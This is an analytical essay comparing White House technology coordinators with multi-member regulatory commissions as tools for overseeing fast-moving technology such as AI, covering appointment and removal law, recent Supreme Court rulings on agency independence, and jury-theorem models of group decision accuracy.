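# Coordinators and commissions: which gives government more capacity to oversee fast-moving technology?

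## What coordinators and commissions are, and how to measure what they add

When no single agency is responsible for a problem, American governments often respond in one of two ways. A president or governor can name one official, whom newspapers often call a "czar", to coordinate the agencies. Or lawmakers can give the problem to a commission, whose several members decide by vote. The federal government has tried one or the other on railroads, radio, wartime production, illegal drugs and the Y2K computer bug, and people have argued for almost as long about whether either works.

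New technology keeps raising the choice between coordinators and commissions because it seldom fits the boundaries between agencies. Artificial intelligence is the current example. A chatbot that deceives customers falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The same model in a weapon falls to the Pentagon, and if it sorts applications for federal jobs, the Office of Personnel Management has an interest. On October 4, 2026, President Trump put senior officials from all three on a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

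Many coordinating bodies already existed. A year earlier, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had counted ten executive-branch groups with some role in overseeing AI or advising on it. They had also found 94 government-wide AI requirements (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), but most concern how the government itself buys, uses and funds AI, and few affect what private developers do.

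### Five designs

A coordinator is one official whose job is to steer several agencies on one problem. The president chooses a White House coordinator without a Senate vote, and no statute establishes the office. A statutory coordinator holds an office created by an act of Congress, which sets its duties and powers, and usually needs Senate confirmation. Congress created an early one in 1944, according to Relyea's testimony to a Senate committee, *Presidential Advice and Senate Consent* (2009). Franklin Roosevelt had been running war mobilization through an office based on his own executive order, and Congress replaced it with one whose director needed Senate approval and served a two-year term.

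Regulators, unlike coordinators, deal directly with companies and the public. One administrator runs a single-head agency. A regulatory commission, such as the FTC (founded in 1914), is a standing body of several members who decide by vote and can make rules, investigate or license. An advisory commission is a temporary body that studies a problem and recommends action but cannot order it.

| Design | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it can order | What money it controls |
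|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House coordinator | President alone | President, at any time | Nothing in its own name | Its own staff costs |
| Statutory coordinator | President, usually with Senate consent | President | Whatever its statute grants, often plans and reviews, occasionally directives | Its own budget; sometimes a review of other agencies' requests |
| Single-head agency | President with Senate consent | President, usually at will | Rules, inspections, licenses and penalties within its statute | Its own budget |
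| Regulatory commission | President with Senate consent, for fixed terms | President; until 2026, often only for stated faults | Much the same as a single-head agency, by majority vote | Its own budget |
| Advisory commission | President, Congress or both | Usually whoever appointed the members | Nothing | A small budget for its study |

These are the usual federal patterns, and particular statutes depart from them. In the states a governor generally stands where the president stands.

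A quorum is the number of members who must be in office or present before a commission can act. Budget certification is a coordinator's power to review agencies' budget requests and declare them adequate or inadequate. For-cause removal protection means an official can be fired only for stated faults. For FTC commissioners, Congress specified inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president could fire an FTC commissioner without any such reason.

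The table understates the influence of White House coordinators. *Presidential use of White House “Czars”* (Pfiffner 2009), a political scientist's testimony to the Senate, compares them with army staff officers, who advise line officers but cannot command. White House aides may pass on the president's orders but cannot legally give their own. In practice they often make important decisions, which hold as long as the president backs them. A coordinator who loses an argument with a cabinet secretary can appeal to the president, but only so many times, and the secretary still controls hiring and the budget. Clayton fits two rows of the table. The director of national intelligence holds a statutory office with powers over the intelligence agencies but not over the FTC, and Clayton's standing with the FTC on the task force comes from Trump.

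### Where "czar" comes from

The press's word "czar" blurs these distinctions. *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) finds the word in use since at least Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. It describes a Clifford Berryman newspaper cartoon from September 7, 1942, in which three of Roosevelt's wartime chiefs, Leon Henderson (prices), Donald Nelson (production) and Emory Land (ships), share a single throne in crowns and ermine. They are puzzling over where to fit the economic czar who is about to join them. The cartoon mocked the number of coordinators, and Roosevelt appointed the fourth a month later.

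Journalists have since used the name "czar" for people with very different jobs. They gave it to John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the Y2K bug, but also to a deputy secretary of the interior and the head of the White House office that reviews regulations, both of whom needed Senate confirmation. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) used it in reporting Clayton's appointment.

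Senators tried to define "czar" in 2009, after President Obama made a run of appointments. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-805* raises the question of whether the term covers only White House staff and policy coordinators or a larger group that includes officials whose offices are set in statute. Nobody settled the question. Pfiffner's working definition excludes anyone the Senate confirms, but one of the main examples of a frustrated czar in the testimony is the director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy, whom the Senate does confirm. A *Washington Post* survey from that autumn, cited in the Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge*, found 18 new czars outside Senate confirmation and four left over from the previous administration. Such a count is a poor measure of capacity because it gives an adviser with little authority the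 same weight as one whom the whole cabinet obeys.

### The Brownlow report of 1937

Five years before the cartoon, a committee had proposed a presidential helper very unlike a czar. Roosevelt set up the President's Committee on Administrative Management, an advisory commission, in 1936, when the New Deal had produced more agencies than he could supervise. Louis Brownlow, a former journalist and city official, chaired it, with the political scientist Charles Merriam and the public administration specialist Luther Gulick as the other members. The Brownlow Committee's *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (1937) compares the executive branch, with its hundred or so agencies, to the sheds and silos that pile up on an old farm.

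Among other remedies, the Brownlow Committee proposed a staff of no more than six assistants to the president, who were to have "a passion for anonymity". They would collect what the departments knew before a decision and make sure the departments knew what the president had decided afterwards. They would not issue orders, make decisions or stand between the president and the department heads.

The committee was much harsher on commissions. Congress had created more than a dozen independent regulatory commissions since the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, and the committee called them a headless "fourth branch" of government. Its main complaint was that voters hold the president responsible for how the laws work, but the president could not direct the commissions, so nobody answered for how they used their power. It also objected that it was unfair for the same commissioners to bring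 cases and then judge them. Elsewhere in the report, it criticized boards of any kind as slow, split into cliques, and filled with laymen who leave before they learn the work.

The committee planned to move each commission into a department and split it into two sections. An administrative section under the department's secretary would write rules, investigate complaints and prepare the record. A judicial section, whose members would serve long, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, would decide the cases. The attack on commissions and the limits on presidential aides both come from the principle that every administrative task should have a single responsible head who answers to the president. A modern White House czar who gives orders violates that principle about as much as an independent commission does.

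The report offers little evidence. The committee conceded that the commissions had so far been honest and competent, and it never compared a commission's record with a department's. It came closest when it remarked that departments already administered over twenty regulatory laws and, by common consent, had done so well. It also predicted forty to fifty commissions within a decade. When the Hoover Commission reviewed the executive branch in the late 1940s, it dealt with nine and was content to leave them independent if their chairmen gained more administrative power, according to *An Appraisal of the Hoover Commission Approach To Administrative Reorganization*.

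Congress adopted the report's proposal for aides but not the rest. Three weeks after the report came out, Roosevelt announced a plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, and members who feared a presidential power grab opposed reorganization. The Reorganization Act of 1939 gave the president six assistants and authority to propose reorganization plans that Congress could veto, but it left the commissions unchanged.

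The argument came back in 1971, when the Ash Council, President Nixon's advisory panel on government organization, proposed replacing several commissions with single administrators. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, was not persuaded. It saw the same faults in agencies with one head, and attributed them to the difficulty of regulating large parts of the economy and to Congress's frequent failure to say what the regulation is for. It saw benefits in a body that no one person dominates, including a variety of experience and a tendency toward moderation, but allowed that a single administrator might do better where a field needs a sharp break with existing methods. It also thought five members were ordinarily enough for a commission. Above all, it wanted an empirical comparison of commissions and executive agencies doing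 similar work, which neither side had.

### Measuring capacity

Oversight capacity is government's ability to learn what is happening, judge it, act on it in time and keep doing so. It has six parts that a new post or body might add, and a seventh, results, that the other six are meant to produce.

Access to information comes first, because an office cannot judge a technology without it. A White House coordinator can ask agencies for their papers but cannot legally compel a company to hand over anything, whereas a regulatory commission may have subpoena power. Congress also needs information, and White House posts are a poor source of it because presidents can claim executive privilege for their advisers. According to the Wilson Center's commentary, the administration sent no witness when a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on czars in October 2009.

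Expert staff can make sense of the information. One can measure this capacity by comparing their number and knowledge with how much they must check. In *Summary of the Report of the Committee on Administrative Management*, Roosevelt (1937) told the public that the entire Bureau of the Budget was then spending $187,000 a year while handling budgets of billions.

Binding powers let an office issue orders that a company or an agency must obey. They count for more when the office has used them, so its record of rules, penalties and directives matters as well as the statute. Budget leverage is the ability to move or block money, either the office's own or, through certification, somebody else's.

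Speed is the time from the first sign of a problem to a decision that takes effect. The Brownlow Committee was sure that boards are slow, but ACUS argued that having several members need not much reduce an agency's ability to anticipate problems. Testing these claims requires data, and speed should be judged against the pace of the technology. Two years may be fast for a railroad rate but too slow for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

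Continuity of leadership covers how long leaders stay, how long their seats sit empty, and whether the office outlives the president who created it. A commission can lose its quorum and stop work, while a White House post can disappear overnight. Congress can help end such a post by cutting off its funding, as it did in 2011 and 2014 laws that barred spending on the salaries of four named White House and Treasury advisers, including the coordinators for health reform and for energy and climate.

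Results are changes in the world, such as fewer deaths, fewer breaches or the end of a shortage. They should also include damage done elsewhere. Gulick said in 1946 that the wartime "czardoms" generally "got results" and also caused a great deal of confusion for other programs. Measuring only whether each czar met his own target would have missed that confusion.

### Why results are hard to credit to a post

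A scholar whom the Congressional Research Service quotes describes the typical moment when a president appoints a coordinator, or czar: the public is angry, many departments are involved, opponents say the president is asleep, and there is no time or money for a real reorganization. The appointment is the one thing the president can do that day. Coordinators therefore typically start when the problem is near its worst, which distorts any comparison of conditions before and after the appointment.

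In an invented example, a monthly count of incidents fluctuates between 20 and 80 with no lasting trend, and the president appoints a coordinator the first time it passes 75. A few months later the count will very probably be lower, even if the coordinator has done nothing. Conversely, if the problem is growing steadily, a coordinator who slows its growth will look like a failure because the figures still get worse each year. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what the figures would have been without the coordinator, which nobody observes.

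Other changes tend to accompany the appointment. Congress votes money, agencies reassign staff, and companies grow careful because the president is watching. The coordinator causes some of these changes, but others would have happened anyway. Failures are just as hard to attribute. The Wilson Center's commentary treats the Clinton health plan of 1993, which a White House task force wrote largely without the health secretary, as the model of how czars fail. Her exclusion clearly hurt when she had to defend the details before Congress. But a bill that large had many opponents, and it might have failed under a cabinet secretary too.

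This is why scholars can read the same history and disagree. One scholar in the Congressional Research Service's survey concludes that czars generally fail to solve the problems they take on, while the scholar who described the angry public thinks they sometimes achieve real success. Both may be right about the cases they have in mind, but czars get the hard problems, so a low success rate would not by itself show that appointing one is a weak approach. Commissions are hard to judge for the same reason, since Congress also tends to create them after something has gone wrong, and their effects can take decades to appear.

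The steps between an oversight body's action and a later outcome, such as a fall in deaths three years on, are easier to trace than the outcome itself because records link them to the action. If a coordinator declares an agency's budget request inadequate and the agency sends back a larger one, the letters and the two sets of figures connect the act to the change. If a commission subpoenas a company's safety tests and then orders a recall, the file shows how the subpoena led to the recall.

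## What the law lets each design do

Legal authority determines whether a coordinator can send back an agency's budget request or a commission can subpoena a company's safety tests. The main limit on White House coordinators is the Appointments Clause in Article II of the Constitution. It requires the president to nominate "Officers of the United States" and appoint them, with the Senate's consent, to offices Congress has established by law. Congress may let the president, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers without a Senate vote. The clause does not apply to ordinary government employees.

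### Why a White House coordinator cannot give orders

Much therefore depends on who counts as an officer. The Supreme Court set out its test in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had picked four of the six voting members. The Court held that an officer is anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States", and that people who write binding rules and sue to enforce them have such authority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions, later reduced the test to two elements. The post must carry some of the government's sovereign power, meaning the power to bind other people, and it must be continuing rather than occasional.

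A White House coordinator has no legal authority over anyone, because the president can hire staff and give them whatever duties he likes but cannot create an office. If a president told his coordinator to order a company to withdraw a product, the company would have a strong case against the order, since the coordinator would be acting as an officer in an office that Congress never created.

In 2014 the Congressional Research Service examined three "czars" to see whether they were advisers or officers. The White House director of urban affairs, whose post President Obama created by executive order, was clearly an adviser. The director could press agencies hard because the president listened to him, but the order did not change any agency's legal powers. The drug director was a closer case. Most of the job is planning and evaluation, which looks like advice, but Congress also let the director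 hire officers, award grants and move money between agencies. Those powers, along with Senate confirmation and cabinet rank, make the director look like a principal officer.

The third was the "pay czar", a special master whom the Treasury secretary appointed under the 2008 bank bailout law to rule on executive pay at rescued companies. His final rulings bound those companies. The bailout's inspector general suspected that anyone with that much independence needed Senate confirmation. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed because the secretary could fire him at will, the job was narrow and temporary, and the Treasury could still review his decisions. One doubt remained because Congress had never expressly created the post. The pay czar shows that a coordinator can gain binding power without a new statute when a department head who already holds that power delegates it. The coordinator then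 works for that department head and can use only the department's existing powers.

### When advisers can refuse to testify

Congress can question White House coordinators even though the Senate never confirmed them, despite a common complaint that it cannot. The Congressional Research Service found no legal connection between confirmation and Congress's power to investigate, which covers confirmed and unconfirmed officials alike. Neither has a legal duty to answer until a committee issues a subpoena. Confirmation helps in practice because senators can get a nominee to promise cooperation under oath. But committees had voted to hold nine cabinet-level officials in contempt since 1975 for withholding documents, and they had sought testimony from unconfirmed presidential advisers on more than 70 recorded occasions.

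Advisers can resist a subpoena by claiming one of two privileges. The deliberative process privilege covers advice that officials anywhere in the executive branch give before a decision. It is weak against Congress because committees decide for themselves whether to accept it. Courts also set it aside where there is reason to suspect misconduct. The presidential communications privilege is stronger because it rests on the Constitution. The federal appeals court in Washington narrowed it in 1997, in a case about an investigation of a former agriculture secretary, and again in 2004, in a case about pardon records. On the service's reading of those rulings, the communication must concern a power that belongs to the president alone, such as pardons or command of the armed forces. The president or a close White House adviser must also have written it, or requested and received it. Even then, an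 investigator can overcome the privilege by showing a need for information that is not available elsewhere.

By that reading, a national security adviser has a good claim to the privilege, but a coordinator for energy, health or consumer technology has a poor one, because Congress gives the power to act in those fields to the agencies. Even a poor claim can delay testimony for a long time. In 2007 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, over the firing of several U.S. attorneys, and President Bush ordered her not to appear. The House voted for contempt, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute, so the House sued. In 2008 a district court rejected the claim that senior advisers have absolute immunity from such subpoenas, and the administration appealed. Miers testified only after Bush had left office, in a closed session under a compromise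 with the Obama administration. If a technology changes every few months, a delay that long would help an unwilling adviser nearly as much as immunity.

### Part-time and informal advisers

A president can also bring in outsiders who keep their private careers. Congress created the category of special government employee for them, and they may serve with or without pay for no more than 130 days in any 365, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* (2018). Only some of the ethics rules for regular employees apply to them, while a full-time presidential appointee may not earn any outside income. The looser rules exist because few experts would give up their careers to give short-term advice. These rules are better suited to experts who explain a technology to officials than to those who steer policy on it while still working in the industry.

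Friends who only offer the president their opinions are not employees, and none of these rules apply to them, however often they talk. But in the 1970s the Office of Legal Counsel considered an informal adviser who had begun calling and chairing meetings of officials and coordinating the government's work on one issue. It concluded that he needed a formal appointment, with the ethics duties that come with it. A president therefore cannot lawfully let an informal adviser do a czar's work without a formal appointment, though somebody has to notice that the adviser has taken on that role.

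### The 2009 hearings and the spending riders

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the Constitution took up these questions on October 6, 2009, and the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee did so on October 22. Some senators worried about unaccountable power, which was an old complaint. In 1971 Senator Ernest Hollings had objected that he could no longer learn textile policy from the commerce secretary, because both of them had to ask a White House aide. One scholar wanted the Senate to confirm senior White House staff, but only from January 2017, so that Congress would consider the long term.

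Others defended the president's right to choose his own advisers. One commentator compared White House aides to the personal staff of a member of Congress, whom nobody expects the president to vet. John Podesta, who had run Obama's transition, argued that problems spread across many agencies need a strong central place in the White House. Both sides had a point, but the case for letting presidents choose freely is strongest when the aide only advises. Congress had drawn that distinction during the Nixon administration, when it decided that the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, had become more than a personal aide. It required Senate confirmation for future directors. The director at the time, Roy Ash, had objected that he was the president's agent and ran no programs affecting the public.

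In 2011 Congress turned to riders, which are conditions on spending attached to appropriations laws. The riders barred pay and expenses for the coordinators for health reform and for energy and climate, the White House director of urban affairs, and a Treasury adviser on the auto industry and manufacturing. Congress repeated the version that Obama signed on December 23, 2011 in the law of January 17, 2014. The 2011 provision also covered "substantially similar positions", to stop the White House from renaming the jobs. The administration objected that the president has a constitutional prerogative to seek advice from whomever he chooses, inside or outside the White House.

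Riders like these can close an office, but they cannot stop a president from taking someone's advice. Congress could also cut the number of aides the president may hire, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that he could then turn to people outside government. A statutory coordinator is less exposed because only another act of Congress can abolish the office, although Congress can still deny it adequate funds.

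### How commissions got their independence

By contrast, Congress gave regulatory commissions binding powers from the start, and the dispute has been over whether the president could control the commissioners.

The leading case, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), began when Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman on the FTC, without giving a reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay. The government had a good precedent in *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court had let the president fire a postmaster without the Senate's agreement. But the Court unanimously ruled for Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the FTC used no part of the executive power, because it helped Congress when it investigated and reported, and helped the courts when it recommended remedies in antitrust cases. Congress could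 therefore protect commissioners from being fired without cause.

Congress relied on that ruling when it created dozens of agencies. Within weeks, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board and cited the decision as its reason. The Securities and Exchange Commission was one of a few commissions that never had the protection in writing, but presidents and courts generally treated its members as if they had it.

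In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend protection from at-will removal to an agency with a single director. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. For the next six years, an independent regulator needed several members to be lawful, which gave Congress a reason to choose a commission even if it thought one administrator would do the job better.

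### Trump v. Slaughter

That legal advantage ended on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the previous one, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary, leaving the commission split two to two. In March he fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any fault, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* plainly covered the FTC. The Supreme Court blocked that order, took the case before the appeals court had finished, and ruled for Trump six to three.

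Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the text of Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. The framers chose a single president over an executive council because, as Alexander Hamilton argued, a council makes it hard to know whom to blame. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so he needs officers. If he could not fire them, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters could no longer hold him responsible for it. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which in 1789 wrote the laws for the first departments on the assumption that the president could already dismiss their heads.

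The majority then took the premise of *Humphrey's Executor* literally. The 1935 ruling protected officials who used no executive power, but the FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. In rulings between 1976 and 2020, the Court had already called each of these powers executive. Roberts said the Court was overruling whatever was left of the 1935 ruling. He added that independence from the president had never meant independence from politics, because an agency that does not fear the president tends to defer to Congress instead.

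Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution contains no general rule on removal and that the Constitutional Convention never discussed one. Hamilton had written in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers as well as to appoint them. Congress had been creating commissions with removal protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. Sotomayor also argued that Congress would never have given these bodies so much power if it had known that the president would control them, and that the Court had ended their independence while leaving them that power.

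Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, largely accepted that last point. He noted that the commissions' powers to make rules and judge disputes had passed to the president. Congress could take them back, but the president would probably veto the bill, so recovering a power that Congress had granted by a simple majority would take two-thirds of each house. Gorsuch quoted with approval the Brownlow Committee's complaint about a "headless" fourth branch, but he did not want the president to inherit everything that branch had done. He wanted courts to limit how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies.

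The ruling settles who can fire a commissioner, but none of the opinions offers evidence that commissions regulate better or worse than single administrators. The majority based its case on accountability, much as Brownlow did in 1937, and Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority knew whether the change would bring the promised benefits.

### What the Court left open

The Supreme Court decided only the FTC's case, but its reasoning applies to any commission that writes binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues on the government's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions without cause. Sotomayor's list of affected commissions included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest thing the federal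 government has to an expert commission for one dangerous technology.

The majority set aside the judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court. It also said nothing about inferior officers or the career civil service, whose job protections rest on separate precedents. A commission's engineers and economists outlast its members, and if the president could fire them at will too, the agency's technical expertise would be as vulnerable as its leadership. The government's lawyer had conceded at argument that the government's reasoning extends to inferior officers and perhaps further.

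The majority also treated the Federal Reserve separately, in a second decision on the same day. The Fed's board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced he was firing one of them, Lisa Cook, whose term was to run until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). He alleged that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board.

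By five to four, the Court in *Trump v. Cook* let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Roberts as writing that the governors would in practice serve at will if the Court accepted the government's argument. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in the majority in both this case and the FTC case.

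The Court treated the Fed differently for historical reasons. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in the republic's early decades, influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The founders feared political manipulation of money, and the Court saw the Fed as continuing that tradition. Sotomayor accepted the history but asked why the same reasoning should protect only agencies that deal with money. Her objection is strong, since nuclear safety also suffers if a regulator lets elections influence its decisions. But no founding-era agency regulated reactors or software, so a new technology commission could hardly claim the exception.

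Even the Fed's protection has unclear limits. The Court declined to define "cause", as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out, so Trump may try again to fire Cook after giving her a hearing.

### What still separates a commission from a single administrator

| Feature | Regulatory commission | Single-head agency | After *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Several members, by vote | One administrator | Still different |
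| Party balance | Often a limit on seats per party | None | Different on paper, but the president can fire the other party's members |
| Quorum | Required at some commissions | Not relevant | Still different |
| Term | Fixed and often staggered | Usually none | A fixed term no longer guarantees any time in office |
| Dismissal | Until 2026, often only for stated faults | Usually at will | Now the same at the FTC and probably at most others |
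| Senate confirmation | Yes | Yes | The same before and after |
| Statutory powers | Rules, investigations, penalties, licenses | Rules, investigations, penalties, licenses | The same before and after |

The remaining differences depend on one another. No more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to the same party, but the law does not require the president to fill the other two seats promptly, and he can now fire whoever holds them at will. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor warned that a president could shrink a commission to its chair alone, which would make it a single-head agency in practice.

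Still, having several members can matter even if they all serve at will. A chair needs the votes of at least some colleagues, and a dissenting member can publish objections that a deputy administrator would have to keep private. Firing a commissioner is also public, which some presidents will want to avoid. These safeguards are weaker than the old protection from removal, and they depend on how much a president minds the publicity.

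*Slaughter* also changes what a White House coordinator can do. Before 2026, a commissioner who disliked a coordinator's plan could ignore it, because the president could not fire him for that. Now a coordinator who speaks for the president has the same leverage over commissioners as over cabinet secretaries. Gorsuch worried about what a president could do to a disfavored company by combining the powers of several agencies. Combining those powers would also help a coordinator who wanted the FTC and the cabinet departments to act together on a new technology. Trump had already increased White House control in 2025, when he extended its review of regulations to many independent agencies.

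### What Congress could do next

The Congressional Research Service set out several ways for Congress to limit the president's control over the commissions. Congress could take back some of the powers it gave them, or abolish them and divide their work among other agencies. The Senate could refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress could require confirmation for more of the officers below commission level. Each option would work by weakening the agency or leaving its posts vacant, so none is well suited to strengthening oversight.

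Congress could instead add procedural hurdles. Under a quorum rule, a president who fires too many commissioners must get the Senate to confirm replacements before the agency can work again. The National Transportation Safety Board has such a rule, but many commissions do not. A supermajority rule would require more than a bare majority, so the president's party, which usually holds a majority of one, would need at least one vote from the other side to act. The service warned that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

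How much protection a supermajority rule gives depends on whether it requires a fixed number of votes or a share of the members in office. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other. If the law requires four votes, the president's side needs one opponent to agree. If he fires both opponents, the commission cannot act until the Senate confirms another member. If the law instead requires four-fifths of the members in office, the three who remain after the firings can act without an opponent's vote.

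A fixed number of votes is therefore the stronger safeguard, but it only restrains a president who wants the agency to act. A president who wants a regulator to leave an industry alone can fire two commissioners, leaving the commission without the quorum or the votes to act. Several federal commissions have already lost their quorums and had to suspend some of their work. If developers do not need a license to release a product, they can carry on while the commission is stalled.

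## One decider or several: models and laboratory experiments

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed Congress's legal reason to prefer commissions, so the case for them now depends much more on whether several people decide better than one. Mathematicians have studied the question since the eighteenth century, and economists have tested it in laboratories with students acting as central bankers.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

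The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group must choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each member picks the correct one with probability p. If p is above one-half and the members' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of members n, the formula that Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, give for this classical case comes to

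$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k members are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to win the vote.

Suppose each member is right 70% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of seven 87.4%. Each extra pair of members adds less than the last, which fits ACUS's view that five are ordinarily enough. The theorem's effect reverses if each member is right only 40% of the time, when a majority of five is right less than 32% of the time. A commission that misunderstands a technology will therefore be wrong more often than one person who misunderstands it equally badly.

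The theorem assumes all members are equally able. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), adding weaker members lowers the group's average ability but also gives it more chances to outvote a mistake, and either effect can be larger. If one expert who is right 90% of the time sits on a commission with four people who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The Brownlow Committee's complaint about laymen on boards is strongest in a case like this, provided somebody can identify the expert in advance.

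The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. The question of whether a given AI model can help someone break into a power grid has a correct answer, at least in principle. How much risk the public should accept in return for cheaper software is partly a question of values, so a majority vote on it does not establish the truth.

### Shared information and shared pressure

Independence is the assumption that real commissions are least likely to meet. Even in a secret ballot, members who never speak to each other can make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence. Commissioners read the same staff report, hear the same company witnesses and often have the same training.

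Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, uses a standard model of this problem in which each member copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgment. If the leader is as able as the members, the correlation between any two members' votes is π². If five members are each right 70% of the time and copy an equally able leader half the time, each votes correctly 85% of the time when the leader is right and 35% when the leader is wrong. Overall, the majority is right 75.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% if the members voted independently, so the gain over one person is well under half as large. Adding two more members makes the result very slightly worse. A huge commission would be right only when the leader was, or 70% of the time.

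The leader could be a dominant chair, a staff director or, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president. A commissioner who fears dismissal has a reason to copy the leader more often. If the members in the example copy the leader nine times in ten, the majority is right 70.1% of the time, and the five paid members provide roughly one opinion.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent opinions in a group. If the correlation between members' votes is γ, then n members are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. Five members who copy half the time have a correlation of 0.25 and are equivalent to two and a half. Adding members with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/γ, which here is four. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI models that graded 1,000 items was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine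 were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Nine human experts may share fewer mistakes than nine language models, but correlated votes reduce the number of independent opinions in the same way.

Some kinds of dependence do less harm. Braha and de Aguiar studied groups whose members copy one another and include a few people whose views never change. A large group of this kind is still right more often than its average member, though it never becomes certain to be right. Dependence can even help if members tend to err in opposite directions. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits this result to Ladha (1992). It is one argument for limiting how many seats each party can hold on a commission. If Democrats and Republicans misjudge an industry in different ways, some of their mistakes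 cancel out. If a president fires all the members of one party, the commission loses that benefit as well as their votes.

When members share what they know in discussion, their votes become more alike and so less independent, but each member also judges on better evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgment, except when a persuasive member is wrong or the shared evidence is misleading.

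### Which mistakes a structure makes

Condorcet's model treats all errors alike, but approving a dangerous product and blocking a useful one are different mistakes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1984; journal version 1986) builds a model around that distinction, in which fallible people screen projects. A hierarchy passes a project only if every level approves it. A polyarchy has several separate deciders, and a project goes ahead if any of them accepts it.

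Suppose each reviewer passes 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers' errors are independent. If a product needs approval from two reviewers, 64% of good products and 4% of bad ones pass. If approval from either of the two is enough, 96% of good products and 36% of bad ones pass. When equal numbers of good and bad products apply, a single reviewer and both two-reviewer rules have the same 20% error rate. If the two kinds of error are also equally harmful, choosing among these arrangements only trades one kind for the other. Three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, passing 89.6% of good products and 10.4% of bad ones.

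The best structure depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In this example, requiring two approvals is better than a majority of three when approving a bad product does more than four times the damage of refusing a good one. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favor polyarchies were more plausible, but they were writing about economic projects in general. If a failed product could do damage far beyond the company that sells it, the ratio might be much higher than four.

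The same arithmetic applies to coordinators. A White House office that must clear an agency's rules before they take effect adds a level to a hierarchy. It will stop some bad rules and some good ones. If the agency's own reviewers and the White House each pass 80% of the good rules they review, 64% get through both. A third level of review at the same rate would lower that to 51%.

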